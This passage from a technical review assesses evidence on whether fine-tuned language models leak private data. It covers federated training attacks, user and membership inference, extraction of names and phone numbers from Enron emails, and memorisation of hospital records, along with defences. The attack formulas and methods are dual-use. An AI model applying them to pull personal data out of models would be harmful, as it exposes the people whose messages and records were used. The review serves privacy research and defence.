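The gradient of this expression with respect to $W$ is always $W_0 - W_{\text{ref}}$. Plain gradient steps therefore give

$$W = W_0 + c\,(W_0 - W_{\text{ref}})$$

where $c$ grows with each step. The weights move further in the direction in which they already differed from the joke model, and the sensitive text supposedly caused much of that difference. The second method trains a small neural network to predict how sensitive text changes the weights, and it worked better.

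The passive form of the attack alters only the attacker's own copies of the model. It recovered 125 of the 200 strings from Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter model that the clients fine-tuned with adapters, and 111 from the smaller GPT-2.

These are much stronger signs of memorisation than the court results, but the conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the words before each secret and could be wrong twice. The researchers wrote the strings by hand, and some are not very random. One card number differs in only a few digits from the sequence 14, 15, 16, 17, 18, 19, 20, 20.

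The amount of training matters even more. A client that takes part in a fifth of 700 rounds and makes five passes over its data each time trains on its text about 700 times. When Rashid and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model for only 15 passes, without federated learning, they extracted 11 of the 200 strings, or 32 after amplification. They attribute the lower numbers to the shorter training.

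They also looked for 125 sensitive passages that were already in the Enron emails, over half of which occurred more than once. On these passages, the passive attack did little better than querying the saved models without altering them.

The membership inference results are weak throughout. The strongest form of the attack on BERT, which had the server's help, recognised 122 of the 200 planted strings. But it also wrongly identified 87 of 200 similar strings as being in the data, so only 58 percent of its positive identifications were correct, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

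Saving older models is practical for a hospital but hardly for a phone, because a phone seldom takes part in training more than once. When the participants are phones, engineers who can access the intermediate models are better placed to try it.

### A client that interferes with training

A malicious client can do more than save models. In the active form of Rashid and colleagues' attack, the client averages the victim-round models it has found, amplifies the result $G_A$, and mixes it with its own honestly trained model $G_L$ before sending it to the server:

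$$\alpha\, G_A + (1-\alpha)\, G_L$$

This puts the victims' text back into the global model between the rounds they take part in. It raised the number of strings recovered from Gemma to 137 out of 200.

The study's highest figure, 142 strings or 71 percent, also requires the server to give the attacker the victims' individual models and a record of when they took part. Describing 71 percent as what one malicious client can achieve is therefore misleading, though the server's help added only five strings. With the same help, the attack recovered 80 of the 125 Enron passages.

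*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) reports even higher extraction rates for a client acting alone. One malicious client among ten trained only on examples designed to draw out 100 secrets it had never seen, all held by other clients. It extracted between 83 and 100 percent of them from every model tested, including five that the clients fine-tuned with LoRA. The attack did not make the global model worse at its normal tasks, so the other participants would have had little reason to suspect it.

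This experiment also used heavy repetition. Each of the ten clients made ten passes over its data in each of 80 rounds, so a client holding a secret trained on it about 800 times. The attacker contributed a tenth of each round's average, which is realistic for a small group of hospitals but not for a round of 1,000 phones.

### Comparing one round with the next

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, reduced the repetition by using each example only once. They trained models with four clients for 60 rounds on Enron emails, Reddit comments and US court cases. The attacker was again one of the clients.

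Their attack combines the global models from two successive rounds. If a client has just trained on a phone number, the new model should give its digits a higher probability than the old one did, even if they are not yet the most likely digits. The attacker therefore favours tokens whose probability has risen:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(v) \propto \pi_T(v)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\pi_T(v) - \pi_{T-1}(v)}{\tau}\right)$$

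Here $\pi_T(v)$ is the probability that the model from round $T$ assigns to token $v$, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the change counts. In practice, the attacker first discards very unlikely tokens.

Suppose the new model gives the digit 1 a probability of 0.40 and the digit 7 a probability of 0.35, while the old model gave them 0.42 and 0.15. Under the new model alone, 1 is more likely. With $\tau = 0.1$, the formula multiplies the score for 1 by 0.82 and the score for 7 by 7.4, so 7 becomes about eight times as likely as 1.

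For the main test, Guo and colleagues took documents that the clients had used in the latest round, gave the model the first 80 percent of each and asked it for the rest. Comparing successive models increased the similarity between the output and the original by 13.4 percent for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, according to their results section, although their introduction gives 21.4 percent. The method helped less on Reddit comments, which are short and contain few names.

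An attacker who already has 80 percent of an email may not need the rest. The attack still worked with only the first 30 percent, but less well. Replacing about 40 percent of the prompt's words with synonyms, while leaving names and numbers unchanged, also weakened the attack and largely eliminated near-perfect reconstructions.

The researchers also had the models generate text from only a start-of-text marker. Some outputs closely resembled training emails, but a close resemblance does not always reveal much private information. In one example, the model had learned the template of a stockbroker's automatic message, but the private details differed between the two messages compared. One reports the purchase of 20 shares and the other of 50, at different prices and on different days.

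A count by hand is therefore more informative. Guo and colleagues checked the names, dates, email addresses, phone numbers and web links in the 30 percent of reconstructions closest to the originals. The 8-billion-parameter model had 14 of 84 right (17 percent) after round 3 and 44 of 118 (37 percent) after round 60. They describe this as a comparison with the pre-trained model, although the earlier version had already been through three rounds.

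This increase is better evidence that federated fine-tuning causes leaks than the small net gain in the court study. It still overstates how much the model memorised about particular people, because a model that has learned the usual format of Enron's email addresses can complete many of them.

### Larger models and ordinary text

Guo and colleagues found that larger models leaked more. The table shows how often a completion in the last ten rounds was almost identical to the original.

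| Parameters | Nearly identical completions |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.0% |
| 3 billion | 1.2% |
| 8 billion | 1.5% |
| 13 billion | 2.0% |

A model 13 times as large produced twice as many near-copies. The largest model also belongs to an older generation of Llama than the others, and the two larger models trained with smaller steps.

With LoRA adapters of rank 32, the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models produced little that resembled the training data at any point. These two models are the closest in size to a phone model, but they also learned the task poorly, and an adapter trained until it was useful might leak more.

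A smaller study by Udsa, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues, *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2025), did not find the link with size. They trained models with three clients for three rounds, then used a plagiarism detector, which catches paraphrases as well as exact copies, to measure how often a prefix from one client made the model produce text resembling another client's data.

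For a 3-billion-parameter model, this happened with 1.4 percent of prefixes from dialogues, 0.8 percent from question answering and 0.05 percent from summarisation. It never happened in classification, where the outputs were too short for the detector to judge. A different way of sampling the output roughly doubled the dialogue rate, to 3.0 percent.

On dialogues, prefixes from the same client did only slightly better than those from another client, at 1.5 percent. If the model had linked particular beginnings to particular continuations, a client's own prefixes should have done clearly better, so many of the matches may be common phrases that could appear in any conversation. The gap was wider in question answering, at 1.5 percent for the same client and 0.8 percent for another.

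Udsa and colleagues found no consistent difference in memorisation between federated training and training on all the data in one place. They note that earlier work with planted strings found less memorisation under federated learning, and they suspect the kind of text explains the disagreement. Averaging clients' updates weakens the effect of a planted string, which occurs in the data of only one or a few clients, but reinforces ordinary phrases that occur in many clients' data.

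## Private messages, email and typed text

Suppose Leila texts her sister Nora that Tomasz starts chemotherapy on Monday. She adds his new phone number, asks Nora not to tell their mother, and signs off with "big hug, L xx", as she does in almost every message. Nora replies that she will ring him tonight. A model then trains on what Leila typed.

| Leak | What the attacker starts with | What the attacker could learn |
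|---|---|---|
| User inference | A few other texts by Leila | Leila's messages were in the training data |
| Membership inference | The exact sentence about Tomasz | Someone whose data the model trained on wrote it |
| Extraction | The words "Tomasz starts" | "chemotherapy on Monday" |
| Extraction from a redacted copy | The thread with names and numbers blacked out | Tomasz's name and phone number |
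| Gradient inversion | The update from Leila's phone | The words she typed, perhaps in order |
| Inference of unstated traits | Leila's update or adapter | Perhaps her age or home region |

Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, used gradient inversion on Gboard's next-word model and recovered typed words with high accuracy, along with much of their order. User inference, membership inference and extraction require access to the trained model but not to an update. Researchers have tested user inference and extraction on real emails.

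### Detecting whose writing a model trained on

Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, built a test for user inference. The attacker collects $m$ texts by the person, none of which needs to be in the training data, and computes

$$\hat T = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{P_\Phi(x_i)}{P_{\text{ref}}(x_i)}$$

Here $P_\Phi(x_i)$ is the probability the fine-tuned model gives to text $x_i$, and $P_{\text{ref}}(x_i)$ is the probability under a reference model, usually the base model. If $\hat T$ is above a threshold, the attacker concludes that the person's data was used. For a single text, this compares losses in the same way as membership inference. But the model was not trained on these texts, so it can only predict them better because of what it learned from the person's other writing, such as Leila's sign-off or the names of her friends.

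Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo on half the users in each dataset and kept the other half for comparison. They set aside a tenth of each user's texts for the attacker. The score in the table is the probability that a random user from the training half ranks above a random user from the other half, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Data | Users | Median texts per user | Score | Participants detected at 5% false alarms |
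|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 136 | 279 | 0.88 | 28% |
| News articles (a "user" is a website) | 2,839 | 87 | 0.66 | 11% |
| Reddit comments | 5,194 | 144 | 0.56 | 7% |

The Enron result is the most worrying, but it rests on few people. Each half had 68 people, so 28 percent is 19 people, and at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent the attack detected only three. Even detecting 28 percent would be of limited use to someone checking a large population. If one in 100 of the people checked had taken part, only about one in 19 of those flagged would be a real participant.

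The Reddit comments also differ from text messages because the researchers removed comments shorter than 250 tokens. Short messages give the attacker less information, though the attacker still scored 0.73 with only one email per person.

### Who is easiest to detect

Kandpal and colleagues derive a limit on how high the score can go on average. If the fine-tuned model and the reference model have each learned their data perfectly, then

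$$\bar T \le \alpha_u\,\chi^2(D_u \,\|\, D_{-u})$$

where $\alpha_u$ is the share of the training data that comes from user $u$, and the $\chi^2$ term measures how much that person's writing, $D_u$, differs from everyone else's, $D_{-u}$. People are therefore easier to detect if they contribute a lot of the data or write unusually.

The average participant contributed 1/68 of the Enron training data but only about 1/2,600 of the Reddit data, so for equally unusual writing, the limit is about 38 times lower on Reddit. Emails are also more distinctive because their greetings and signatures contain names. When the researchers extended the Reddit data from four months to six, nearly doubling the number of users, the score fell from 0.60 to 0.56. A keyboard model trained on text from millions of people should be much harder to attack in this way, although this study did not test one.

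The same reasoning suggests limiting how much each user contributes. When news "users" had a repeated phrase in all their articles, the score was 0.77 with 100 articles per user and close to 0.5 with five. A limit works only when there are plenty of other users to learn from. A model meant to learn one person's style would lose most of the data it needs.

Other simple measures helped less. Removing duplicate articles lowered the attack's score on news from 0.66 to 0.59. Training would have to stop very early to help, because the attack reached 95 percent of its final score on news after only 5 percent of training, when the model could still improve a lot.

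A larger model did not make the users easier to detect. On news, GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters gave a score of 0.65, about the same as the version a tenth its size. The larger model predicted everyone's text better, so the gap between participants and non-participants hardly changed. Model size does affect extraction, since larger models usually reproduce more of their training text.

### Newer tests

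When a person's score is an average over their texts, one odd text can raise it a great deal. *Source-balanced Capped Fisher* (Liu, Zou and Zhu, 2026) limits the effect of each text by comparing it with texts from people known not to have taken part. If a fraction $q$ of those texts score at least as high, the text counts as $-\log q$, up to a maximum of $-\log 0.05$.

Suppose one person has two texts that each score in the top 15 percent, and another has one text in the top 1 percent and one at the very bottom. The second person has the higher average without the maximum, 2.30 against 1.90. Applying the maximum lowers the second person's average to 1.50, so two fairly unusual texts count for more than one extreme text.

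Liu and colleagues tested the method on the same three datasets and on comments by developers of the Chromium browser. On average, it separated participants from others better than the four earlier methods they compared it with. They used the smaller GPT-Neo model, so their results don't show how the method performs on current large models.

They also give a way to control false accusations. The attacker ranks the suspect against $L$ further people known not to have taken part, and the smallest error rate the attacker can then claim is

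$$\frac{1}{L+1}$$

The Enron test had only 25 such people, so the lowest error rate it could support was 1 in 26, or 3.8 percent. A messaging company could more easily find enough of them by using accounts opened after the training ended.

Membership inference has improved too. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, look only at tokens the fine-tuned model predicts wrongly and check whether it gives the correct token a higher probability than the base model does. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on news, they detected 46.7 percent of the training texts at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, compared with 15.8 percent for an earlier method. Older tests may therefore also understate the risk for messages, although results on news articles are weak evidence for that.

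### Signatures and habits

Removing names from messages does not remove the writer's habits. To measure how much a habit reveals, Kandpal and colleagues took a short run of tokens from one of a real user's texts and inserted it into all the others. A five-token run raised the score on news from 0.63 to 0.69, and a ten-token run raised it on Reddit from 0.56 to 0.65. Leila's "big hug, L xx" is about that long. It contains no full name, phone number or address, so a filter that looks for identifiers would probably leave it in.

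The inserted phrases appeared in every text, so they were more regular than most people's writing habits. Someone who signs off in five different ways should be harder to detect.

In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a GPT-2 model on court cases after masking every identifier that their software found. Membership inference on single sentences still scored 0.82, compared with 0.96 for the model trained on the unmasked text, because the remaining words were enough to recognise many of the sentences as training data.

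User inference works only if the attacker already suspects Leila and has some of her writing. It cannot identify who wrote an anonymous message. Finding that author among many candidates is a separate problem, called authorship attribution.

Habits also explain why limiting each message's influence separately isn't enough. When Kandpal and colleagues applied differential privacy to single Enron emails, the score fell from 0.88 to between 0.65 and 0.68, still well above guessing. Each email had little influence, but a typical user had written hundreds with the same habits. Gboard's guarantee therefore covers everything a user contributes, as *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* explains.

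### Planted phrases in keyboard models

The keyboard models in Google's 2020 experiments had 1.3 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as the smallest GPT-Neo, and a vocabulary of about 10,000 words.

Thakkar, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Unintended Memorization in Federated Learning*, simulated this kind of training with posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They divided the posts among about 392,000 simulated users with 2,000 words each, then planted 90 phrases of five random words, with each phrase shared by 4 to 103 users. After training, they gave the model the first word of each phrase and searched for the most probable continuation.

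| How the text was arranged | Training method | Phrases extracted, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | Ordinary | 42 to 45 |
| Shuffled | Federated averaging | 56 to 58 |
| Grouped by user | Ordinary | 19 to 39 |
| Grouped by user | Federated averaging | 0 to 2 |

Federated averaging on its own made extraction easier. It reduced extraction only when each simulated user held one person's text, as real phones do. Shuffling text across users spreads the copies of a phrase, so the phrase can influence the model in many rounds. If the copies stay with the few people who typed them, most rounds contain none, and in the others the server averages those people's updates with updates from people who never used the phrase. All the models predicted ordinary text about equally well, so the difference in extraction does not come from some models learning less.

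The phrases extracted in the last case were extreme because about one user in 5,000, or roughly 78 people, had typed each of them and nothing else. But the model had retained more than it would readily output. It assigned between 19 and 26 of the phrases a higher probability than any of two million random alternatives, an exposure of about 21 bits.

Google then repeated the test on real phones. In *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data*, Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues (2020) trained a Spanish next-word model for Gboard over 2,000 rounds, with 20,000 phones in each. They added 189 simulated phones, each with 200 sentences, some or all of which were copies of a planted phrase. They then gave the finished model the first two words of each phrase and checked its five most probable continuations for the rest of the phrase. The table shows how many of the three phrases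 in each group they extracted.

| Phones sharing the phrase | 1 copy per phone | 14 copies per phone | 200 copies per phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 16 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Whether the model reproduced a phrase depended more on how many people typed it than on how often one person did. The model did not reproduce a phrase that made up all the text on one phone, even though that phone took part in training about 1,150 times. Real phones took part 10 to 100 times less often than the simulated ones, so the test should overstate the risk to ordinary users.

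The dividing line between four and 16 phones is approximate, because each group had three phrases and the researchers ran the experiment once. They also capped each phone's update and added noise to the average, so these results come from a system with privacy protections. By 2023 Google had extended formal privacy guarantees to all of Gboard's neural next-word models, according to *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023).

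The small vocabulary also gives some protection. A model limited to a list of 10,000 common words cannot suggest "Tomasz" or his phone number unless they are on the list. Large language models build words from smaller pieces and can spell any name or number, so the keyboard results are weak evidence of what an email assistant with billions of parameters might reveal.

### Names and numbers from email

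Lukas and colleagues made the best-known early measurements of such leaks. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on Enron emails, cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and online reviews of healthcare facilities. They tried three attacks, each giving the attacker more initial information than the last. To avoid counting lucky guesses, they excluded identifiers that the base model could already produce. The figures are for the 774-million-parameter version.

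| Attack | Emails | Court cases | Health reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate text without a prompt and collect identifiers | 7% | 23% | 14% |
| Restore a name blacked out in a training text | 13% | 18% | 2% |
| Pick the missing name from 100 candidates | 51% | 70% | 28% |

In the first attack, the researchers had the model write 15,000 passages. They recovered only a small share of the identifiers in the emails, but about a third of the identifiers the model produced were real. An attacker who had not seen the emails could therefore have some confidence in the output.

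To restore a name, the attacker has the model continue the text before the gap, collects names from 64 such continuations, and picks the one that best fits the whole sentence:

$$\hat C = \underset{C}{\arg\max}\; P_\Phi(S_0\, C\, S_1)$$

Here $S_0$ is the text before the gap, $S_1$ is the text after it, and $C$ is a candidate name. Using the text after the gap helps with emails, where the recipient's name often comes at the top. It raised the success rate from 0.7 to 7.3 percent for a GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters.

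Picking from 100 candidates is the most realistic attack for someone who knows Leila. A colleague with a redacted copy of the thread could try the name of everyone in her contacts. The attack succeeds 51 percent of the time on emails, compared with 1 percent for random guessing.

Larger models also leaked more. The attacker restored 6 percent of the missing names in emails with the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and 15 percent with the largest (almost 1.6 billion).

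These models are old, and newer ones can leak much more. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) reports tests on diffusion language models, which fill gaps using the text on both sides instead of writing from left to right. The attacker again had emails with only the identifiers removed. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on Enron raised its exact recovery of email addresses from 1.4 to 40.5 percent and of phone numbers from 0.3 to 28.9 percent.

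The phone numbers are stronger evidence of memorisation because they are harder to guess than email addresses that follow a company's usual format. Colleagues' office numbers may share their first digits, but a random guess at the last four would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. Both figures are close to a worst case, since the attacker had everything except the identifier. They don't apply directly to the models on phones, most of which write from left to right.

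Fine-tuning with adapters such as LoRA should reduce leakage. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* reports that LoRA reduced memorisation in federated training by up to tenfold.

### What Enron can and cannot show

Most of this evidence comes from the emails of one company, Enron, and some base models were already trained on them. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes prompting GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, 5,000 times with a blank email header. Without any fine-tuning, the model's outputs contained 374 different addresses from the Enron emails in its original training data. If researchers fine-tune such a model on the Enron emails, some of the text they extract may come from the original training instead of the fine-tuning.

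Earlier exposure probably has the opposite effect on user inference. A base model already trained on a person's emails improves less when fine-tuned on more of them, which makes the person harder to detect. Kandpal and colleagues therefore expect their results to understate the risk.

Benchmarks can also make email addresses look easier to recover than they are. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), which studies whether later fine-tuning can bring back Enron addresses, takes each person's name from the address itself, so each question already contains much of the address the model is supposed to recover.

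The emails are hardly typical of private messages either. *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes the collection as over 500,000 emails from 150 people's accounts. The study also uses 174,000 emails among members of the World Wide Web Consortium, which are also mostly about work. A family chat has shorter messages and fewer formal signatures, but it may reveal far more sensitive information about health and relationships.

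### People named in other people's messages

Lukas and colleagues distinguish between the people who wrote the training data and the people it contains information about. Most privacy settings and guarantees protect the first group. For example, if Leila writes a message about Tomasz's illness, she can turn off training on her phone, but he can't turn it off for her and may never learn that his illness was in the data.

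Protecting each writer often also protects the people they mention, because it limits how much one person's messages can influence the model. This protection fails when many people write about the same thing. If Leila, Nora and a dozen friends all write about Tomasz's treatment, the model can learn about it even if it would learn nothing from any one of them.

Ramaswamy and colleagues calculate how quickly a privacy guarantee weakens when several users share the same secret. For one user, the guarantee is strong, with a one in 100 million chance of failing outright (a rough reading of one of its two parameters). For 16 users, that chance rises to 53 percent, which is practically no protection.

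The planted-phrase experiments cover only part of this problem, because everyone who shared a phrase typed exactly the same words. Tomasz's friends would each describe his illness differently. A small keyboard model might learn nothing from such varied messages, but a large language model could learn the fact they have in common.

User inference is little help to someone in Tomasz's position, because it compares the model with a person's own writing and he wrote none of these messages. He could not conclude from a negative result whether the model had learned about him.

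Exposure also depends on which text the product trains on. A keyboard learns only from what its owner types, so Nora's reply can enter the data only from her own phone. A model trained on whole email threads takes in both sides of the conversation, including quoted and forwarded text. Lukas and colleagues found that identifiers occurring twice as often leak about twice as often. If Leila had sent her news by email and nine replies had quoted it in full, Tomasz's number would be in the training data ten times.

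## Medical records

Tomasz's hospital records describe him in far more detail than Leila's messages do. They include his name, the date of each treatment and his doctors' reasons for choosing it. Researchers fine-tune language models on records like these to draft follow-up plans or suggest diagnoses, and several groups have measured what the models retain.

Clinicians wrote these hospital records, in fairly standard formats, about thousands of patients. The health data on a phone cover one person and include sleep times, step counts and messages to a doctor. The results therefore apply directly to a hospital that shares a fine-tuned model, but only by analogy to an assistant that learns from its owner's health notes.

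### Hospital letters from Munich

Szep and colleagues worked with two sets of German records from the orthopaedics department of a university hospital in Munich. The larger set contains 26,306 discharge summaries (letters to the doctor who takes over a patient's care) from 1996 to 2014. The other contains 2,553 pathology reports on bone and soft-tissue tumours from 2020 to 2023. Both sets are private, and the researchers kept them inside the hospital's systems, so the base models' training data almost certainly did not include them.

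The models learned to write the follow-up plan for a discharge summary, or to extract facts such as tumour type from a pathology report. Names and other identifiers appeared only in the input text, and the researchers masked any in the follow-up plans before training. The task therefore didn't require the models to reproduce patients' names, so any names they learned were a by-product.

The study covers seven models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, all fine-tuned with adapters. Most of the detailed tests use a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a phone.

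### Dates, postcodes and names

The table shows how many identifiers in the discharge summaries this model completed correctly when it received the 50 tokens before each one. For the last two columns, it also received the identifier's first character.

| Identifier | Base model | Fine-tuned | Base model, first character given | Fine-tuned, first character given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 1 | 1 | 25 | 91 |
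| Dates | 1,339 | 1,342 | 1,460 | 1,606 |
| Postcodes | 775 | 30 | 591 | 0 |
| Addresses | 33 | 2 | 37 | 12 |
| Other | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 2,148 | 1,378 | 2,115 | 1,709 |

The letters contain about 231,000 identifiers, so even the highest total is less than 1 percent of them.

Fine-tuning lowered the total mainly because the model stopped producing postcodes. The base model's 775 correct postcodes had only 19 distinct values, which suggests that it kept guessing a few common codes. The masking probably contributed to the drop, since the follow-up plans contained placeholders where identifiers had been and the fine-tuned model learned to write them too. The number of placeholders in the output rose from 1,788 to 4,507 after fine-tuning.

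Without the first character, dates made up 97 percent of the fine-tuned model's correct answers. Dates in a hospital letter are often easy to guess from the surrounding text. In the sample letter that Szep and colleagues print, for instance, the date at the top is also the discharge date. Fine-tuning barely changed the number of correct dates, so most of them are poor evidence of memorisation.

Correct answers rose sharply after fine-tuning only for names, from 25 to 91, and only when the attacker already had the first letter. The 91 correct answers covered 15 different names, the same number as before fine-tuning. A doctor who signs hundreds of letters is more likely to account for repeated answers than a patient who appears in a few, but the study does not separate staff from patients.

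For the pathology reports, the researchers counted any identifier from the dataset that appeared in the output, even if it belonged to a different report. By this measure, fine-tuning halved the total from 265 to 130. Names fell from 196 to 81 and locations from 25 to 8, while contact details rose from 7 to 10. The number of different identifiers also rose, from 17 to 21. The researchers attribute the drop to a change in style: the base model generates plausible names, some of which happen to match names in the dataset, while the fine-tuned model writes in a narrow clinical style. However, in their main results they report only 6 names before fine-tuning and 11 after, perhaps because they counted fewer attempts, so it is unclear whether leakage of names fell at all.

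How often a name occurred in the discharge summaries was a poor guide to how often the model produced it. According to the fitted trend, a name that occurred 100 more times appeared in only about five more outputs. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) report a finding in *The mosaic memory of large language models* that may explain this. A near-copy of a passage can contribute up to 80 percent as much to memorisation as an exact copy. Hospital letters reuse the same sentences with small changes, so counting exact repeats of a name may miss much of the repetition that contributes to memorisation.

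### Five runs of the same training

Training involves chance, for example in the order the model sees the discharge summaries. A number called the random seed fixes these choices, and changing it shows how much a result depends on chance. Szep and colleagues fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter model on the summaries with five seeds. The table again shows the names the model completed when given the first letter.

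| Model | Correct names | Different names |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25 | 15 |
| Fine-tuned, seed 42 | 91 | 15 |
| Fine-tuned, seed 24 | 36 | 15 |
| Fine-tuned, seed 2431 | 29 | 13 |
| Fine-tuned, seed 4444 | 36 | 12 |
| Fine-tuned, seed 555 | 36 | 15 |

The figure of 91 comes from one unusual run. In the other four, fine-tuning added between 4 and 11 correct names, and no run produced more distinct names than the base model. A looser count, which accepts any name from the letters anywhere in the output, shows no clear effect either. The base model produced 9,638 such names, and the fine-tuned versions averaged 9,835.

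This weakens the study's main claim that fine-tuning on sensitive data carries "a substantial risk" of memorising and leaking identifiers. For names in these letters, the evidence supports only a small increase that varies a lot between runs. The fine-tuned models may still have memorised a few people, since their 12 to 15 names may not be the same ones the base model guessed.

Szep and colleagues also found that fine-tuning made the model assign a much higher probability to the correct names. But they did not compare this increase with results for letters left out of training, so it is unclear how much of it was specific to the patients in the training data.

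The results for other models are mixed. With the first letter given, the number of correct names rose in all four models with 3 billion parameters or fewer and fell in all three larger ones. It rose from 15 to 47 in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and fell from 83 to 48 in a Llama model with 8 billion. This might mean phone-sized models are more at risk, but these figures appear to come from one run per model. Since the same 1-billion-parameter model could score anything from 29 to 91, the pattern may be due to chance.

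### Four ways to reduce the leak

Szep and colleagues tested four defences on the discharge summaries:

- *Differential privacy* limits how much any one letter can change the model during training.
- *Regularisation* adds a penalty during training if the model becomes too confident about identifiers the researchers have marked.
- *Unlearning*, by a method called UnDial, trains the finished model to give marked identifiers a lower probability.
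- *Preference training*, by a method called DPO, shows the finished model pairs of texts, one with identifiers and one with them masked, and teaches it to prefer the masked one.

They repeated training with several seeds for all of these except regularisation. The quality score in the table measures how closely the model's follow-up plans match the real ones, with a maximum of 1.

| Training | Runs | Correct names, average | Range | Quality |
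|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 25 | – | 0.52 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5 | 45.6 | 29 to 91 | 0.72 |
| Differential privacy | 3 | 27.3 | 21 to 31 | 0.70 |
| Unlearning | 5 | 29.0 | 23 to 34 | 0.70 |
| Preference training | 5 | 31.0 | 23 to 38 | 0.72 |

The 27 names that remain with differential privacy may be almost entirely guesses, because the base model gets 25 right without having seen the letters. The researchers conclude that even the best method removes only about 40 percent of the leak, but there may be less room for improvement than that figure suggests. The 40 percent also depends heavily on the one unusual run. Without that run, ordinary fine-tuning averages 34 names, and differential privacy lowers that by about 20 percent.

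Regularisation made the leakage of names far worse. In the one run reported, the model correctly completed names 6,841 times, covering 142 different names. The researchers attribute the method's weak results to conflicting goals in training, which teaches the model to predict the text but also discourages it from predicting names.

Differential privacy gave erratic results when the settings changed. In single runs, a stricter setting leaked more correct names than a looser one (43 against 30), although it should leak fewer. On the pathology reports, the model trained with differential privacy produced 269 identifiers, about twice as many as the ordinary fine-tuned model and almost the same as the base model. It scored 0.55 for extracting facts, compared with 0.86 for ordinary fine-tuning. It had probably learned too little of the clinical style to stop guessing names, which suggests that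 the high identifier count reflects poor training more than a privacy failure.

The study describes differential privacy as unstable to train because it is sensitive to settings such as the batch size. It also describes it as the most stable method because the results varied so little between seeds once those settings were fixed.

The ranking also depends on the attack. When the attacker did not have the first letter but could try each prompt 32 times, the model trained with differential privacy gave 91 correct names, compared with 71 for ordinary fine-tuning, 43 for unlearning and 42 for preference training. Applying preference training after differential privacy raised the number to 107.

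On the 8-billion-parameter model, preference training cut the number of correct names from 48 to 3, compared with 83 for the base model, and lowered the quality score from 0.74 to 0.70. A name count below the base model's means the model has learned not to output even names it could have guessed. It does not show that the training removed the names from the weights, so an attacker who has the model file might still recover them by training it further.

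The dataset did not link letters to patients, so the differential privacy guarantee applied only to individual letters. A patient with many letters, or a doctor who signed hundreds, had weaker protection.

### Patient records from Yale

*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports much clearer signs of memorisation. The researchers fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, one of them already adapted to medicine, on the records of 10,000 patients admitted through the emergency department of the Yale New Haven Health System, leaving in names and dates. The models learned to list the diagnoses from the history of the illness and the laboratory results. The general model's first diagnosis was right in 48.6 percent of cases before fine-tuning and 54.8 percent after.

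To test memorisation, Li and colleagues gave the models the beginning of each training record and checked whether the continuation reproduced at least 30 tokens in a row.

| Tokens given | General model, before | General model, after | Medical model, before | Medical model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00% | 2.29% | 0.00% | 4.63% |
| 200 | 0.69% | 17.26% | 1.03% | 22.27% |
| 500 | 7.24% | 28.17% | 8.82% | 30.52% |

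The increase is too large and consistent to be the result of lucky guesses. However, the study reports these figures only for patients in the training data, so some matches may be standard phrases that the model would also have produced for patients held out of training.

The fine-tuned general model also reproduced 3,192 identifiers across 10,000 outputs. Of these, 2,212 were dates or ages, 901 were names and 79 were locations. Software found the identifiers, and the researchers checked each one against the patient's notes. That check would not exclude a date that was already in the prompt.

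Li and colleagues do not report how many identifiers the model produced before fine-tuning, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 3,192 it could have guessed. The Munich base model got more than 1,300 dates right without having seen any of the letters. The 901 names are harder to explain by guessing, but some belong to staff. The researchers give the example of a doctor who signed a scan report.

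They also read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the original records and found 128 more sensitive details. Of these, 30 were identifiers that the software had missed, and 23 of those gave only the patient's sex. The other 98 fall outside the usual definition of an identifier, and include 19 mentions of drug, alcohol or tobacco use, 29 laboratory or clinical findings, and 32 mentions of who had described the patient's history, such as a daughter. Removing names and dates before training would leave most of these details in place.

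Stopping training early reduced memorisation but didn't prevent it. Exact matches had already increased substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, but the medical model's diagnoses kept improving until the seventh. After the seventh pass, 7.5 percent of records had a match, compared with 11.6 percent after the tenth.

Several differences between the studies could explain why the Yale models seem to have retained more. The Yale adapters were larger, with a rank of 64 instead of 8. The Yale tests also allowed long continuations, which gave the models more chances to reproduce training text than the Munich limit of 25 tokens. If the Yale models were trained to predict both the notes and the diagnoses, that would explain much of the gap.

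Later training on other material may not remove what a medical model has memorised. Li and colleagues took a model trained on clinical guidelines and research abstracts and fine-tuned it on exam questions. Judging by the overlaps they report, the model could still reproduce between 59 and 93 percent of the passages it had reproduced before the fine-tuning. These passages came from published text, so the result is only indirect evidence about patient records.

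### Why medical histories are hard to score

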